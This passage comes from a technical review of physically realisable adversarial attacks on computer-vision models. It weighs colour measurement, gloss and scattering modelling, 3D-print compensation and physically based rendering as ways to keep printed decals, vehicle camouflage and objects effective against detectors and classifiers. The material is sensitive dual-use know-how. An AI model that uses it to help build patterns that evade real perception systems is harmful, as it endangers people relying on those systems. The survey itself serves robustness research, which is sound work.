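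| UPerNet-ConvNeXt-T (closed-set) | 5.0% | 6.0% | No |
| UPerNet-Swin-T (closed-set) | 3.7% | 3.5% | No |
| CLIPSeg, "a car" | 55.3% | 43.4% | Yes |
| CLIPSeg, "a parked car" | 53.6% | 41.4% | Yes |
| YOLOv8n (detector) | 6.2% | 4.4% | Yes |
| FCOS (detector) | 6.6% | 5.6% | Yes |
| Faster R-CNN (detector) | 3.4% | 2.7% | Too close to call |
| RetinaNet (detector) | 5.4% | 5.1% | No |

The measured colours made the attack stronger on three of the six closed-set models and weaker on CLIPSeg and two of the four detectors. The gains contradict the usual assumption that making an attack printable can only weaken it.

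Some of these differences deserve less weight than others. With three runs for each palette, a clear difference would arise by chance about one time in ten even if the palettes were equally good, so one of the seven could easily be luck. DeepLabv3-R101 shows a gain of 12 points, but it found only 27% of the vehicles before the attack, so the gain applies to a minority of the images. The detector rates are low throughout, and any decal would produce much of each rate. In the first run, the measured colours did better on all six closed-set models, but after two more runs they did better on only three.

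The experiment does not show how much measuring printer colour reduces the fabrication gap. Shrestha and colleagues scored both decals in simulation, and they do not report converting the screen-colour decal to printable colours before scoring it. Printing would shift half of that decal's colours by at least 8.0, and its success rate could then fall, or possibly rise. Someone would have to print and photograph both decals to find out.

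Colour was also just one of the constraints on these decals. The optimisation removed detail too fine for an aerial camera to record, favoured flat areas of colour, and kept the design close to the cargo marking. In a separate test with a smaller patch, imposing all these constraints together cut success on SegFormer-B0 from 4.2% to 0.1%. This fall is weak evidence about the effect of colour, because the other constraints changed at the same time. Some of the 4.2% may also have depended on colours and detail that a real print would lose.

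### Eleven palettes compared

Shrestha and colleagues first suspected that the measured palette helped because it was duller and smaller. A limited palette might push the optimiser towards broad, simple shapes that survive being photographed from a height. To test this, they optimised eleven more decals, one with the measured palette again and ten with other palettes. They kept all other settings the same and scored the decals on SegFormer-B0.

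| Palette | Number of colours | Mean chroma | Attack success |
|---|---|---|---|
| Measured | 8 | 32.8 | 15.1% |
| Half the chroma | 8 | 16.4 | 10.3% |
| 1.5 times the chroma | 8 | 47.7 | 14.6% |
| Twice the chroma | 8 | 58.6 | 14.2% |
| Fewer colours | 3 | 31.9 | 11.0% |
| Fewer colours | 5 | 31.7 | 11.9% |
| More colours | 16 | 34.0 | 10.7% |
| More colours | 32 | 33.7 | 12.6% |
| Random hues A | 8 | 30.2 | 3.5% |
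| Random hues B | 8 | 32.8 | 11.3% |
| Random hues C | 8 | 27.5 | 13.6% |

The more vivid palettes did about as well as the measured one, which suggests that dullness did not help. Only the dullest palette lost much from a change of chroma. Performance also showed no trend as the number of colours rose from 3 to 32.

The random palettes made the largest difference. Each kept the lightness and chroma of the eight measured colours but gave every colour a random new hue. Success ranged from 3.5% to 13.6%, a spread about three times as large as the variation between repeated runs with one palette. The particular colours therefore seem to matter more than how many there are or how vivid they are. Shrestha and colleagues do not know why the measured colours suited this model.

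One reason to measure a printer's colours is that a generic palette can match the printer's gamut in size and vividness and still give a misleading estimate of an attack's strength. Similarly, a test with one printer may not predict the result with another, even if the two have similar specifications.

The evidence is thin, however. Each palette had a single run, and differences below about 4 percentage points could be due to chance. Only SegFormer-B0 was tested. The measured palette scored highest of the eleven, but three random palettes are too few to show whether many others would do as well.

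### Predicting the printed colour

A palette restricts the optimiser to colours that the printer can make. An attacker can also use measurements to predict what the camera will record for any colour in the file. The attacker applies this prediction to the texture before passing it to the model, so the optimiser works on an approximation of the photograph.

Wiyatno and Xu (2019), in *Physical Adversarial Textures That Fool Visual Object Tracking*, used one of the simplest possible predictions. They optimised posters that made a tracking system lose the person it was following. For each of the red, green and blue channels, they assumed

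c′ = a·c + b,

where c is the value in the texture, c′ is the value in the photograph, and a and b are constants. Six numbers therefore describe the whole process. During optimisation they took the values from their simulator, and before each real-world test they fitted them once to a colour target displayed in the scene. The fit covers the lamp and the camera as well as the poster. They describe the poster as "digital", so it may have been a screen, in which case the fit says nothing about ink.

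The formula can represent a warm lamp, a dim room or a general loss of contrast. Wiyatno and Xu assume a matte surface, a distant light like the sun and an exposure that saturates no pixels. Even under those conditions, the formula would fail with a real printer. Suppose the printer turns white (1, 1, 1) into (0.90, 0.90, 0.88) and pure red (1, 0, 0) into (0.70, 0.18, 0.15). Both colours have a red value of 1 in the file, but their printed red values are 0.90 and 0.70. A formula that uses only the red channel must give both the same printed value. The printed red also depends on the green and blue values, because the inks that remove green and blue light absorb some red light too.

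In *TRAP*, a study of printed patches that misdirect robot arms, Huang, Zhu and colleagues (2026) avoid this problem with a small neural network. It takes all three colour values together and has two layers of 16 units, for a total of just under 400 adjustable numbers. They trained it on a digital colour board and a photograph of the same board after printing. It can learn that the red value prints darker in pure red than in white, and its output can level off at the edge of the gamut, where a more vivid input colour no longer changes the print.

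The network still treats every pixel separately, so two pixels with the same colour in the file always get the same prediction, whatever their position or surroundings. It therefore cannot represent ink spreading into a neighbouring area, or a lamp that lights one side of the patch more strongly. It also learns the effects of the lamp and camera along with those of the printer, so its predictions may be wrong in another room.

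Huang, Zhu and colleagues show that the corrected image looks more like the real photograph than the uncorrected one does. They do not report how often the attack succeeds with and without the correction, so their results do not measure how much it helps.

Purnekar, Tondi and colleagues (2025), in *Print and Scan Simulation for Adversarial Attacks on Printed Images*, trained two networks to transform whole patches of an image, 256 pixels on a side. The training patches came from 100 digital images of faces and from scans of copies printed on one laser printer. Pix2Pix was trained on matched pairs of digital and scanned patches, and CycleGAN on unmatched patches. Each simulator was trained against a second network, itself trained to distinguish simulated scans from real ones, which pushed the simulator towards realistic results.

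These simulators process neighbouring pixels together, so they can reproduce effects that depend on more than one pixel, such as spreading ink and the dot pattern of the print. The structural similarity between simulated and real scans was 0.84 for Pix2Pix and 0.87 for CycleGAN, where 1 means the images are identical. However, the simulators model only one printer and one scanner. A flatbed scanner always views the page from straight above under the same lighting, so its images don't include the changes in viewpoint and lighting that occur outdoors.

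Purnekar and colleagues tested the simulators against a classifier that identifies which printer produced a document. Reprinting the altered document on the same printer restores the traces the classifier looks for, which makes this attack harder than most. They used two standard optimisation methods on 20 documents. With ordinary EOT, the classifier misidentified the printer for 25% of the reprinted documents with one method and 20% with the other. With the simulators added, the rates rose to 70% and 65%.

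This increase cannot be attributed to the simulators alone, because Purnekar and colleagues also raised the limit on how far the attack could change the image from 0.15 to 0.40. In the parts of the image where the attack succeeded, the average squared change was about five times as large. A stronger pattern would probably have survived reprinting better even without a simulator. Jan and colleagues' smaller increase is better evidence that learned simulation helps, because they held the size of the change fixed.

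### Twenty objects from a high-end 3D printer

The strongest published results for 3D-printed adversarial objects were achieved without any reported colour measurement. In *Towards Transferable Targeted 3D Adversarial Attack in the Physical World*, Huang, Dong and colleagues (2023) made 20 objects with the TT3D method, which changes an object's colours and slightly alters its shape. They optimised ten of the objects to make the classifier ResNet-101 give each one a specific wrong label, and the other ten to do the same with DenseNet-121.

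*Towards Transferable Targeted 3D Adversarial Attack in the Physical World* tested objects printed on a Stratasys J850 Digital Anatomy, a PolyJet machine. Its supplement says the printer can accurately reproduce the textures, but gives no colour-difference figure to support this. The researchers filmed each object by circling it with a smartphone for about 20 seconds on each of three backgrounds, then took 200 frames from each video.

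The printed ResNet-101 objects succeeded in 76% to 92% of frames, depending on the background, with a mean of 83%, compared with 89% in renderings. For DenseNet-121, the photographed rates were 79% to 85%, with a mean of 82%, compared with 97% in renderings. Printing and photography appear to have lowered the success rate by about 6 points for ResNet-101 and about 14 for DenseNet-121. The comparison is rough because the rendered rates are averages over 100 objects and the photographed rates over only ten. If the ten printed objects were easier or harder than average, the true gap could be quite different.

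Other changes had effects of a similar size. For the printed ResNet-101 objects, changing only the background shifted the success rate by 15 points. When Huang, Dong and colleagues rendered their digital objects in two other programs, success against ResNet-101 fell from 89% to 84% in Blender and 61% in MeshLab. Against DenseNet-121, it fell from 97% to 89% in Blender and 75% in MeshLab. Switching renderers could therefore lower the success rate more than going from the original renderer to a real object.

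They also tested the same photographs on classifiers they had not optimised against. The table gives some of the results for the ResNet-101 objects, with the photographed rates averaged over the three backgrounds.

| Classifier | Rendered | Photographed | Change in points |
|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-101 (the original target) | 89% | 83% | −6 |
| ResNet-152 | 79% | 78% | −1 |
| Swin-B | 70% | 68% | −2 |
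| ResNet-50 | 79% | 58% | −21 |
| EfficientNet-B0 | 59% | 30% | −29 |
| VGG-16 | 58% | 27% | −31 |

Every classifier was tested on the same ten objects with the same printing errors, yet the apparent loss ranged from 1 to 31 points. A printer's colour error therefore cannot determine the fabrication gap by itself, because the effect of a given error depends on the classifier. This fits the mixed results from Shrestha and colleagues' two palettes.

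TT3D is a problem for the view that attackers have to measure colour. It used EOT with random changes of viewpoint, distance, contrast and blur, and its objects still kept most of their strength when printed. Measurement could still matter if either of two explanations is right. TT3D's expensive printer may have made smaller errors, leaving less to correct. TT3D also penalises visible departures from the original object, which may have kept its colours close to those of ordinary things and away from the edge of the gamut. Neither explanation has been tested, but printing the same objects on a cheaper printer would help to separate them.

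### When no two prints are the same

Proponents of measurement still have to answer Athalye and colleagues' objection that colour errors vary from print to print. A detailed correction may even fit chance errors in the first print that never recur.

This objection does not make measurement useless. The printed colour can be written as

printed colour = f(c) + e,

where f(c) is the average result of requesting colour c and e is the part that changes between prints. Measurement can estimate f from several prints, and randomisation then has to cover only e, together with the lighting and the camera.

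The benefit may be modest. In the earlier example, the lowest combined gain was 0.35 (0.5 for lighting times 0.7 for colour error), so the texture needed a contrast of 0.29 to reach 0.10 in the final image. Suppose measurement shows that the printer's gain is 0.90 and never varies by more than 0.05. The lowest combined gain rises to 0.425 (0.5 times 0.85), and the required contrast falls by about a sixth, to 0.24. Most of the remaining requirement comes from the lighting, which a printed chart does not measure.

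How much to rely on measurement and how much on randomisation depends on how consistent the printer is. If ten prints of one chart differed from each other by a ΔE00 of about 2 and from the file by about 14, measurement could correct most of the error. If they differed from each other by 10, randomisation would have to account for much more of it. Shrestha and colleagues' median of 14.4 comes from a single chart, so it includes both the printer's repeatable error and any error peculiar to that print.

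Researchers who measure printer colour also use randomisation. Shrestha and colleagues draw new values for the ink response, the material's reflectance and shine, and the lighting at every optimisation step. Huang, Zhu and colleagues use EOT alongside their colour network. Purnekar and colleagues apply each of their simulators with 50% probability, together with random rotation, zoom and brightness changes.

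Purnekar and colleagues also tried to imitate the variation between prints. When they checked their simulators, they first added random noise to the digital image, so that the same image gave a slightly different result each time. But this noise changes each pixel independently, and much of it averages out over a patch of colour. A new ink cartridge or a worn print head can shift one colour in the same direction across the whole object. To imitate such a shift, a simulator would have to vary f itself from one simulated print to the next, by an amount estimated from repeated prints.

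## The view that gloss and scattering must be measured

A flat scan of a colour chart records how a printer's inks look from one direction under one lamp, so it misses the moving highlights of a glossy surface and the blur that scattering causes in a translucent one. Random changes to the whole image reproduce neither effect well, so an attacker may need to measure both in the material that will carry the pattern. Zhang, Chen and colleagues (2022) reach a similar conclusion for robotics in *Close the Optical Sensing Domain Gap by Physics-Grounded Active Stereo Sensor Simulation*, where they call capturing object materials a key to credible simulation.

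### How roughness shapes a highlight

A highlight comes from light that bounces off the top of a material without reaching the ink. Microfacet models describe the surface as a mass of microscopic flat mirrors, called facets, that tilt at slightly different angles. With the matte reflection included, the BRDF is

f = ρ/π + D·F·G / [4 (n·l)(n·v)].

The first term is the matte reflection, with albedo ρ, and the second is the highlight. The direction n points straight out of the surface, l points towards the lamp and v points towards the camera. The product n·l is the cosine of the angle between n and l.

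D describes how many facets face the right way. A facet can reflect the lamp into the camera only if it faces h, the direction halfway between l and v. In GGX, the version that Zhang and colleagues use,

D = α² / (π [(n·h)²(α² − 1) + 1]²).

The roughness α is close to 0 for a polished surface and 1 for a very rough one. In some rendering programs the user sets the square root of α instead, so a roughness of 0.5 in one paper may be the same as an α of 0.25 in another.

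F is the share of light that each facet reflects, and the rest enters the material. When light meets the facet head-on, this share is F0, which depends on the refractive index. Elek, Sumin and colleagues (2017), in *Scattering-aware Texture Reproduction for 3D Printing*, measured an index of 1.5 for their printing resins, which gives F0 = (0.5/2.5)² = 0.04, or 4%. The share rises to about 9% at 60° from head-on and about 39% at 80°, so even a dull surface can shine when the camera looks along it towards the light.

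G is the fraction of facets whose neighbours block neither the lamp's light nor the camera's view of them. The denominator corrects for the angles at which the lamp and camera face the surface.

Suppose the lamp and camera are both straight in front of the surface. Every cosine is then 1, G is 1, F is F0 and D is 1/(πα²). The highlight term becomes F0/(4πα²) and the matte term is still ρ/π, so

highlight / matte light = F0 / (4α²ρ).

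With F0 = 0.04 and an albedo of 0.5, the peak of the highlight on a glossy surface (α = 0.1) is twice as bright as the light returning from the ink. On a matte surface (α = 0.5), the peak is only 8% as bright as that light.

The ratio is higher for dark inks because the highlight adds the same amount of light to any ink. The next table compares a light ink and a dark ink at the peak of the highlight, on a scale where a perfectly white matte surface gives 1.

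| Surface | Light ink | Dark ink | Light ÷ dark |
|---|---|---|---|
| No highlight | 0.70 | 0.20 | 3.5 |
| Matte (α = 0.5) | 0.74 | 0.24 | 3.1 |
| Glossy (α = 0.1) | 1.70 | 1.20 | 1.4 |

If the camera's exposure makes everything above 1 pure white, the two inks look identical under the glossy highlight.

### How much of the pattern a highlight covers

A glossy highlight is intense but narrow. When a lamp is straight in front of a flat sign with α = 0.1, the highlight falls to half its peak once the camera moves about 7° to one side. A camera equally likely to be in any direction in front of the sign has less than a 1% chance of being within that angle.

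On a curved object, some part of the surface nearly always faces the right way to produce a highlight. If a cylinder is 60 cm across and the lamp and camera are far away in the same direction, the bright part of the highlight is a stripe about 4 cm wide at α = 0.1. At α = 0.5, the stripe is about 23 cm wide but adds very little light.

Gloss should therefore cause rare but severe failures on a flat sign, and a small, persistent loss on a rounded object. The failures on the sign could barely lower an average success rate over many views. The small loss on the rounded object might still matter if the highlight crosses the part of the pattern that affects the model most.

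Larger light sources make bright reflections more common. Suppose a polished object is lit only by a window 1 m wide and 1.25 m high, facing it from 2.5 m away. The window's reflection is about 1.3 times as bright as the matte reflection from a surface with an albedo of 0.5, and it is visible from a much wider range of angles than the reflection of a small lamp.

### Scattering as a blur

Unlike a highlight, the blur from subsurface scattering affects the pattern from every viewpoint. In the simplest description, it is a Gaussian (bell-shaped) spread with standard deviation σ. A pattern of smooth stripes with period p, the distance from one dark stripe to the next, then keeps this share of its contrast:

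exp(−2π²σ²/p²).

With σ = 0.5 mm, stripes with a period of 2 mm keep 29% of their contrast, and stripes with a period of 10 mm keep 95%. Scattering therefore mostly harms fine detail, such as the dense speckles that an attack may use to make its changes to an object less visible. Broad patches of colour lose little except at their edges.

Whether the lost detail matters depends on how large it is in the photograph. The table is based on the assumption that each object spans 200 pixels in the photograph and has the same 0.5 mm spread.

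| Object | Width covered by one pixel | Contrast kept, period of 4 pixels | Contrast kept, period of 10 pixels |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 cm figurine | 0.25 mm | 1% | 45% |
| 20 cm toy | 1 mm | 73% | 95% |
| 2 m sign | 10 mm | over 99% | over 99% |

A close photograph of a small figurine can therefore show a serious loss that would be invisible on a large sign. At twice the distance from the figurine, each pixel covers 0.5 mm, so stripes with a 1 mm period are at the limit of what the camera can record. Losing them in the print then makes little difference to the photograph.

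A Gaussian is an optimistic model of the blur in real resins. Elek and colleagues found that the blur is lopsided, changes with the surrounding inks and has long tails, with light visibly scattering as far as 10 mm into the object. Long tails reduce the contrast of even broad patterns. If 80% of the light spreads by 0.5 mm and the other 20% by 3 mm, stripes with a 10 mm period keep about 80% of their contrast, compared with 95% if all the light spreads by 0.5 mm.

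The amount of scattering also depends on the printing process. In *Pushing the Limits of 3D Color Printing*, Brunton, Arikan and Urban (2015) describe powder-binder prints as nearly opaque and the coloured resins in multi-jet printers, such as PolyJet machines, as highly translucent. A blur measured on one kind of print would be wrong for the other.

### What the inks do to light

To measure scattering, Elek and colleagues printed 0.5 mm and 1 mm slices of each resin and laid them over a sharp edge between black and white. The more a resin scatters light, the more it blurs the edge. They photographed the slices and searched about 34,000 simulated versions of the experiment for the closest match. The simulations took two days on a cluster of 500 computers, but fitting a new set of photographs takes a few minutes on a desktop computer.

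The table gives, for each ink, the average distance that light travels between collisions with particles in the resin and the share of light that each collision scatters rather than absorbs.

| Ink | Red light: distance | Red light: survival | Blue light: distance | Blue light: survival |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| White | 0.17 mm | 99.91% | 0.04 mm | 99.9% |
| Cyan | 0.11 mm | 5% | 0.13 mm | 98% |
| Magenta | 0.40 mm | 98% | 0.10 mm | 90% |
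| Yellow | 0.44 mm | 99.7% | 0.05 mm | 15% |
| Black | 0.20 mm | 35% | 0.15 mm | 35% |

In white resin, red light scatters about 1,100 times on average before it is absorbed, which lets it spread sideways. Blue light scatters about as many times but travels only a quarter as far between collisions. A red detail on a white background can therefore blur differently from a blue one of the same size, and no single value of σ can represent both.

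The method works poorly where an ink absorbs nearly all the light, because the edge is too dark to show any blur. This affected red light in cyan ink, green light in magenta and blue light in yellow. For these combinations, Elek and colleagues printed a colour chart and chose the values that best reproduced it. Elek, Zhang and colleagues (2021) later developed another way to measure printing resins, and checked simulations based on their measurements against complex physical prints.

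### Rearranging the ink before printing

An attacker can allow for scattering by adding a measured blur to the renderer, so that the optimiser stops relying on detail the print will lose. Researchers in computer graphics have tried to preserve the detail instead, by changing where the printer places its inks.

A multi-jet printer builds an object from tiny cells, more than 18 million per cubic centimetre, and puts exactly one material in each. Light passes through the surface, so materials up to a few millimetres below it affect the colour. Brunton and colleagues showed this with two cyan squares in white resin, each about 0.34 mm wide. The square with ink 36 printed layers deep looked darker than the one with ink 9 layers deep, but also larger, because more of the light travelling sideways passed through cyan.

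They therefore spread the colour over twelve thin shells that follow the object's surface, with white material underneath. They chose the materials within each shell by error diffusion. If the nearest available ink makes one cell too dark, the method makes neighbouring cells lighter to compensate. They arranged the inks in each shell separately so that coloured cells would not line up into deep columns that look like large dots.

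Brunton and colleagues printed 24 flat patches, and the colours were close to those their printer model predicted, with a mean difference of 2.3 and a maximum of 6.1 on the ΔE00 scale. These figures cannot be compared with the median of 14.4 that Shrestha and colleagues measured, because Brunton and colleagues first moved every colour into the printer's gamut. They also say the patches tested only the printer model, and they acknowledge that translucency still blurred some details.

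Elek and colleagues tried to remove this blur. Their program simulates how light would travel through a planned arrangement of inks, compares the result with the desired image, and adjusts the arrangement. It repeats this about 20 to 25 times. Where the simulated print is too bright, the program adds dark ink as close to the surface as possible, going deeper only when the upper layers are full. Where a dark area meets a bright one, the dark ink narrows with depth so that it absorbs less of the light spreading beneath the bright area.

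They printed samples of the full colour range in three ways and compared each with the desired colours after moving those into the gamut.

| Method | Mean colour difference (ΔE00) |
|---|---|
| Printer's standard mode | 9.2 |
| New colour calculation, without compensation for scattering | 4.1 |
| New colour calculation, with compensation | 5.7 |

Compensation sharpened detail but made colours slightly less accurate on average. Elek and colleagues describe colour and sharpness as competing requirements, because deeper ink makes colours stronger but also increases bleeding. The standard mode's figure of 9.2 partly reflects a harder test, because it was given the original colours, including those outside the printer's gamut, while the other two methods were given colours the printer could make. The camera was also not fully colour-calibrated.

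Elek and colleagues judged that their compensated prints of six detailed images matched the originals best. They also tried sharpening the images with unsharp masking, a common photo-editing technique that exaggerates contrast along edges, and printing them in the standard mode. This sometimes worked almost as well, especially for images with low contrast. It works less well for strong contrasts because it adds dark ink around edges, which causes more bleeding.

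### The limits of compensation

No arrangement of ink can restore every pattern. Contrast here is the difference in brightness between the light and dark stripes divided by their total brightness, so its maximum is 1. If scattering leaves 29% of the contrast, a pattern that needs a final contrast of 0.2 must be printed with a contrast of 0.69, which may be possible, but one that needs 0.4 would require 1.38, which is impossible. Placing inks in depth can reduce the blur, but Elek and colleagues still found colour bleeding that their method could not remove.

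Thin parts cause another problem, because light can enter one side and leave through the other. *Geometry-Aware Scattering Compensation for 3D Printing* (Sumin, Rittig and colleagues, 2019) extended the method from flat slabs to curved objects, including a globe 5 cm across. Their program links each cell to the nearest point on the surface. In thin parts, it also links cells to points on other sides, so that it can balance the colours wanted on both surfaces. They found that the colours on the two sides of a thin wall cannot be separated perfectly, so they change the desired colours to a combination the wall can produce. An adversarial pattern could therefore be harder to reproduce on a toy turtle's flippers than on its shell.

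Sumin and colleagues also checked the rule that dark ink should stay near the surface by directly optimising the contents of every cell in small blocks of material. The best solutions followed the same trend. In one comparison, the method of Elek and colleagues produced slightly sharper contrast than the direct optimisation, but its overall error was 27% higher. In thin slabs, neither method could entirely stop the colours on one side from affecting the other.

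Both methods assume that white light arrives equally from every direction. Elek and colleagues photographed some prints in direct sunlight and found that the compensated ones still kept more detail than the sharpened ones, but they did not test how well the colours matched. In their earlier study, Brunton and colleagues found that their cyan, magenta and yellow resins changed colour noticeably between simulated daylight and a fluorescent lamp, so an arrangement that looks right under one lamp may look wrong under another.

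Computation time used to be a serious obstacle. *Neural Acceleration of Scattering-Aware Color 3D Printing* (Rittig, Sumin and colleagues, 2021) replaced the slow light simulation with a neural network. In one example, this cut the time from 9,000 minutes (just over six days) to 30 minutes at the same quality. The attacker still needs measurements of the resins and a printer that can control individual cells.

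Elek and colleagues added clear layers to their prints, sanded them and sprayed them with transparent lacquer to remove residue and get a consistent surface. A smooth, lacquered surface has a low α, so it produces strong highlights. An attacker who copied the whole process might reduce the blur but make the object glossier, which can offset the gains in detail.

These experiments compared prints with the intended images, but did not test whether compensation makes an adversarial object more effective. Compensation could help considerably if the pattern depends on details a few millimetres across and the camera is close. If the attacker optimised the pattern with random blur, as Huang, Dong and colleagues did for their 3D-printed objects, the pattern may depend less on fine detail and gain little from compensation.

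### Measuring gloss

The most direct way to measure gloss is to light a sample from many known directions and record its brightness from many others. This gives the BRDF without assuming a formula for it, but needs a controlled arrangement of lamps and cameras. Another approach is to assume a formula such as GGX and fit its parameters so that rendered images match photographs.

A single photograph of a highlight is not enough to determine a surface's reflectance F0 and roughness α, because the highlight's peak brightness depends on the ratio F0/α². A surface with F0 = 0.04 and α = 0.1 has the same peak as one with F0 = 0.16 and α = 0.2, although the second highlight is about twice as wide. Photographs from several angles show the width and can distinguish the two surfaces. The lamp's brightness must also be known or estimated, since a brighter lamp raises the peak too.

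Instruments designed for paper can give wrong readings on translucent materials. Brunton and colleagues explain that some of the light entering a resin leaves outside the small area an ordinary colour meter measures, so the reading is too dark. They used a calibrated camera and broad, even lighting instead. An attacker who relied on the meter would build this error into the renderer and give the optimiser the wrong albedo.

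### A test with robot depth sensors

Zhang and colleagues show how to fit a material to photographs and how much doing so can help. They simulated a depth sensor that projects a pattern of infrared dots onto a scene and records the scene with two infrared cameras. Software calculates the distance to each point by matching the dots between the two images. Glossy and transparent objects reflect or bend the dots, which leaves errors and holes in the depth map. A simulator that treats every surface as matte cannot reproduce these errors.

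Zhang and colleagues used nine matte 3D-printed objects and eight everyday ones, including a golden ball and several bottles. They already had a 3D model of each object with its surface colours. They placed each object to match a simulated scene, with errors below 2 mm and 1.5°, and a robot arm then moved the sensor around it for about two minutes to take photographs.

Their program searched for the lamp brightness and four material properties of each part of the object: roughness, strength of reflection, how metallic the part is, and how much light passes through it. It first tried ten values of each property, then ten values spaced more closely around the best combination. It scored each combination by comparing the rendered and real images in visible and infrared light. The score included differences in pixels and in the features that AlexNet, an image classifier, computed from the images.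 The search took less than an hour per object.

They then used the simulator to train three methods for estimating an object's position and orientation, and tested them on 504 real images. The table shows what share of the estimates for the everyday objects fell within 10° and 10 mm of the truth. The default setting treated all objects as non-metallic and three of the bottles as transparent. The random settings were drawn three separate times.

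| Method | Default materials | Random materials | Fitted materials |
|---|---|---|---|
| PVN3D | 37.2% | 40.0% to 42.2% | 42.6% |
| Frustum PointNets | 34.6% | 36.9% to 39.1% | 39.4% |
| SegICP | 39.1% | 36.5% to 44.9% | 46.9% |

Fitted materials gave the best result for all three methods, 5 to 8 percentage points above the default. They gave no consistent gain for the matte printed objects, as one would expect if the benefit comes from modelling gloss and transparency.

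The fitted materials had a much smaller advantage over random ones. The best random choice came within half a point of them for two methods, and within 2 points for SegICP. This fits the view that randomisation is enough, since roughly plausible gloss in the simulator gave most of the benefit without any measurement. An attacker would not know in advance which random choice would work well, but could vary the materials throughout the optimisation instead of choosing one set.

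Even these differences may be partly chance. Zhang and colleagues report one result for each setting, and SegICP varied widely in their other tests. Without denoising, its accuracy on everyday objects was 50.5% when the renderer traced 8 light paths per pixel and 38.5% when it traced 32, although more paths should make the images cleaner. The choice of score also mattered. When the search used only differences between pixels, SegICP's accuracy was 36.3%, lower than with default materials.

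The experiment also avoids the hardest part of the problem for an adversarial object, which is complicated room lighting. Zhang and colleagues chose an infrared depth sensor partly because its own projector supplies most of the light it records, so they could ignore the room's lighting. If a classifier uses ordinary photographs, the attacker would have to know the lighting as well as the material to predict highlights in them.

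Nor does their material formula suit every printed object. In the published version, the weight of the highlight is

1 − (1 − metallic)(1 − transmission),

where transmission is the share of light that passes through. For opaque plastic, both values are 0, and so is the weight. Taken literally, the formula gives glossy plastic no highlight at all. To simulate a glossy vinyl wrap, an attacker would need to add the highlight to the matte reflection, as in the earlier BRDF.

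### What attack experiments reveal about materials

An attacker can avoid most gloss by choosing a matte material. In the worked example, raising α from 0.1 to 0.5 cut the highlight's peak by a factor of 25 and required no measurement. This weakens the claim that gloss must be measured, at least for attackers who are free to choose the finish. But a successful test on matte film gives little information about how the same pattern would perform on polished car paint.

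Wiyatno and Xu assumed a matte surface but did not test that assumption, because they displayed their posters on a 50-inch television, which produces its own light and has no ink to wash out or blur. The tracker locked strongly onto the pattern in 57 of 80 runs when the drone carrying the camera stayed still, and in 6 of 18 when the drone used the tracker to follow a person.

Wiyatno and Xu attribute the weaker result to motion blur, uneven light and specular reflections, which they had left out of their simulation. They also observed that the moving drone's momentum often caused the tracker to pick up the person again. The fall from 71% to 33% therefore has several causes, and the share due to reflections is unknown.

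They expect that EOT could handle reflections if a better renderer produced them at random during optimisation, and they do not conclude that reflections must be measured. Shrestha and colleagues do something similar when they vary the shine of their simulated decals. Rendering reflections this way would answer the earlier objection that whole-image brightness changes cannot imitate a highlight, because the renderer would put each highlight in a physically plausible place. It may take longer, however, since optimisation converged much more slowly when Wiyatno and Xu widened the range of lighting.

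Huang, Dong and colleagues reported no compensation for scattering in their PolyJet objects, so the results give a rough idea of how much scattering can matter. The whole apparent loss was about 6 points for one classifier and 14 for the other, and scattering accounted for no more than that unless other changes helped the attack. This limit would not apply to a smaller object or a finer pattern.

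To isolate gloss, an experimenter could print one pattern twice, cover one copy with a matte film and the other with a glossy one, and photograph both under the same lights from the same positions. Wiyatno and Xu could not make this comparison with their television test. Zhang and colleagues came closer by changing only the simulated materials, but they were training robots to locate objects, not attacking a vision model.

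Recent papers on vehicle camouflage disagree about how much of the problem remains. *Towards Universal Physical Adversarial Attacks* (Liu, Wang and colleagues, 2026) states that advances such as its own BRDF-based renderer have largely mitigated it. *In-the-Wild Camouflage Attack on Vehicle Detectors through Controllable Image Editing* (Fang, Gong and colleagues, 2026) warns that patterns optimised in simulation may still transfer poorly, because simulation relies on precise information about shape, cameras and lighting. Each judgement supports the paper's own approach, since the first paper concentrates on fooling many different models and the second replaces simulated scenes with edited photographs.

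## The view that a physically based renderer closes the gap

A colour chart corrects for the ink and a fitted BRDF corrects for the gloss, but an outdoor photograph also contains shadows, skylight and reflections from the road. A physically based renderer computes all of these together from models of the scene's materials and lights. If its images matched photographs exactly, a pattern would succeed equally often in both and there would be no fabrication gap.

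Lou and colleagues lean towards this view. They blame weak results in the physical world partly on oversimplified simulation and partly on optimising for average success. *Towards Universal Physical Adversarial Attacks* (Liu, Wang and colleagues, 2026) goes further, stating that how well a renderer can reproduce real scenes largely sets the upper limit on an attack's performance.

### The rendering equation

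Physically based renderers solve the rendering equation, usually approximately. Lou and colleagues use this form:

L_o(x, ω_o) = ∫_Ω f_r(x, ω_i, ω_o) L_i(x, ω_i) (ω_i · n) dω_i.

L_o is the light that leaves the surface at point x in the direction ω_o, towards the camera. L_i is the light that arrives at x from the direction ω_i. As before, f_r is the BRDF and n points straight out of the surface. The cosine ω_i · n accounts for slanting light spreading over a larger area. At 60° from head-on, a beam delivers half as much light to each square centimetre as it would head-on. The integral adds up the light from every direction in Ω, the hemisphere above the surface, that is reflected towards the camera.

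A fuller version adds any light that the surface itself gives off, which is needed to render Wiyatno and Xu's television but not a printed object.

For a matte surface with albedo ρ, the BRDF is ρ/π and the equation shrinks to

L_o = ρE / π,

where E is the total light arriving at the point, with each direction weighted by its cosine. This is the simple renderer's formula, image = Mx + b, with E included in the weights of M. Physical accuracy for a matte surface therefore comes down to computing E correctly at every point.

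This is difficult because the light that reaches a car door from the road has also left the road, so it obeys the same equation. The road in turn receives light from the sky, nearby walls and the door. Renderers therefore have to limit how many bounces they calculate. The simplest count only the light that comes straight from a few lamps, which replaces the integral with a short sum. More accurate ones follow many random light paths through several bounces, which takes longer and leaves some noise in the image.

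### A shadow across a pattern

Suppose, with invented numbers, that a car door in the open gets 80% of its light from the sun, 15% from the sky and 5% from reflection off the road. The door has light stripes with an albedo of 0.60 and dark stripes with an albedo of 0.20. A building then shades half of the door. For simplicity, it blocks only the direct sunlight, so the shaded half receives 20% as much light as before.

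The table gives the values the camera stores, from 0 to 255, using the same approximate gamma encoding as the first section's example.

| Part of the door | Light stripe | Dark stripe | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| In the sun | 202 | 123 | 79 |
| In the shadow | 97 | 59 | 38 |
| In the shadow, with no light from the sky or road | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| In the sun, with five times the exposure | 255 | 255 | 0 |
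| In the shadow, with five times the exposure | 202 | 123 | 79 |

Along a light stripe, the stored value drops from 202 to 97 at the edge of the shadow. This drop of 105 is larger than the difference of 79 between neighbouring stripes in the sun, so the strongest edge on the door comes from the shadow, which the attacker did not design. A light stripe in the shadow is also darker than a dark stripe in the sun.

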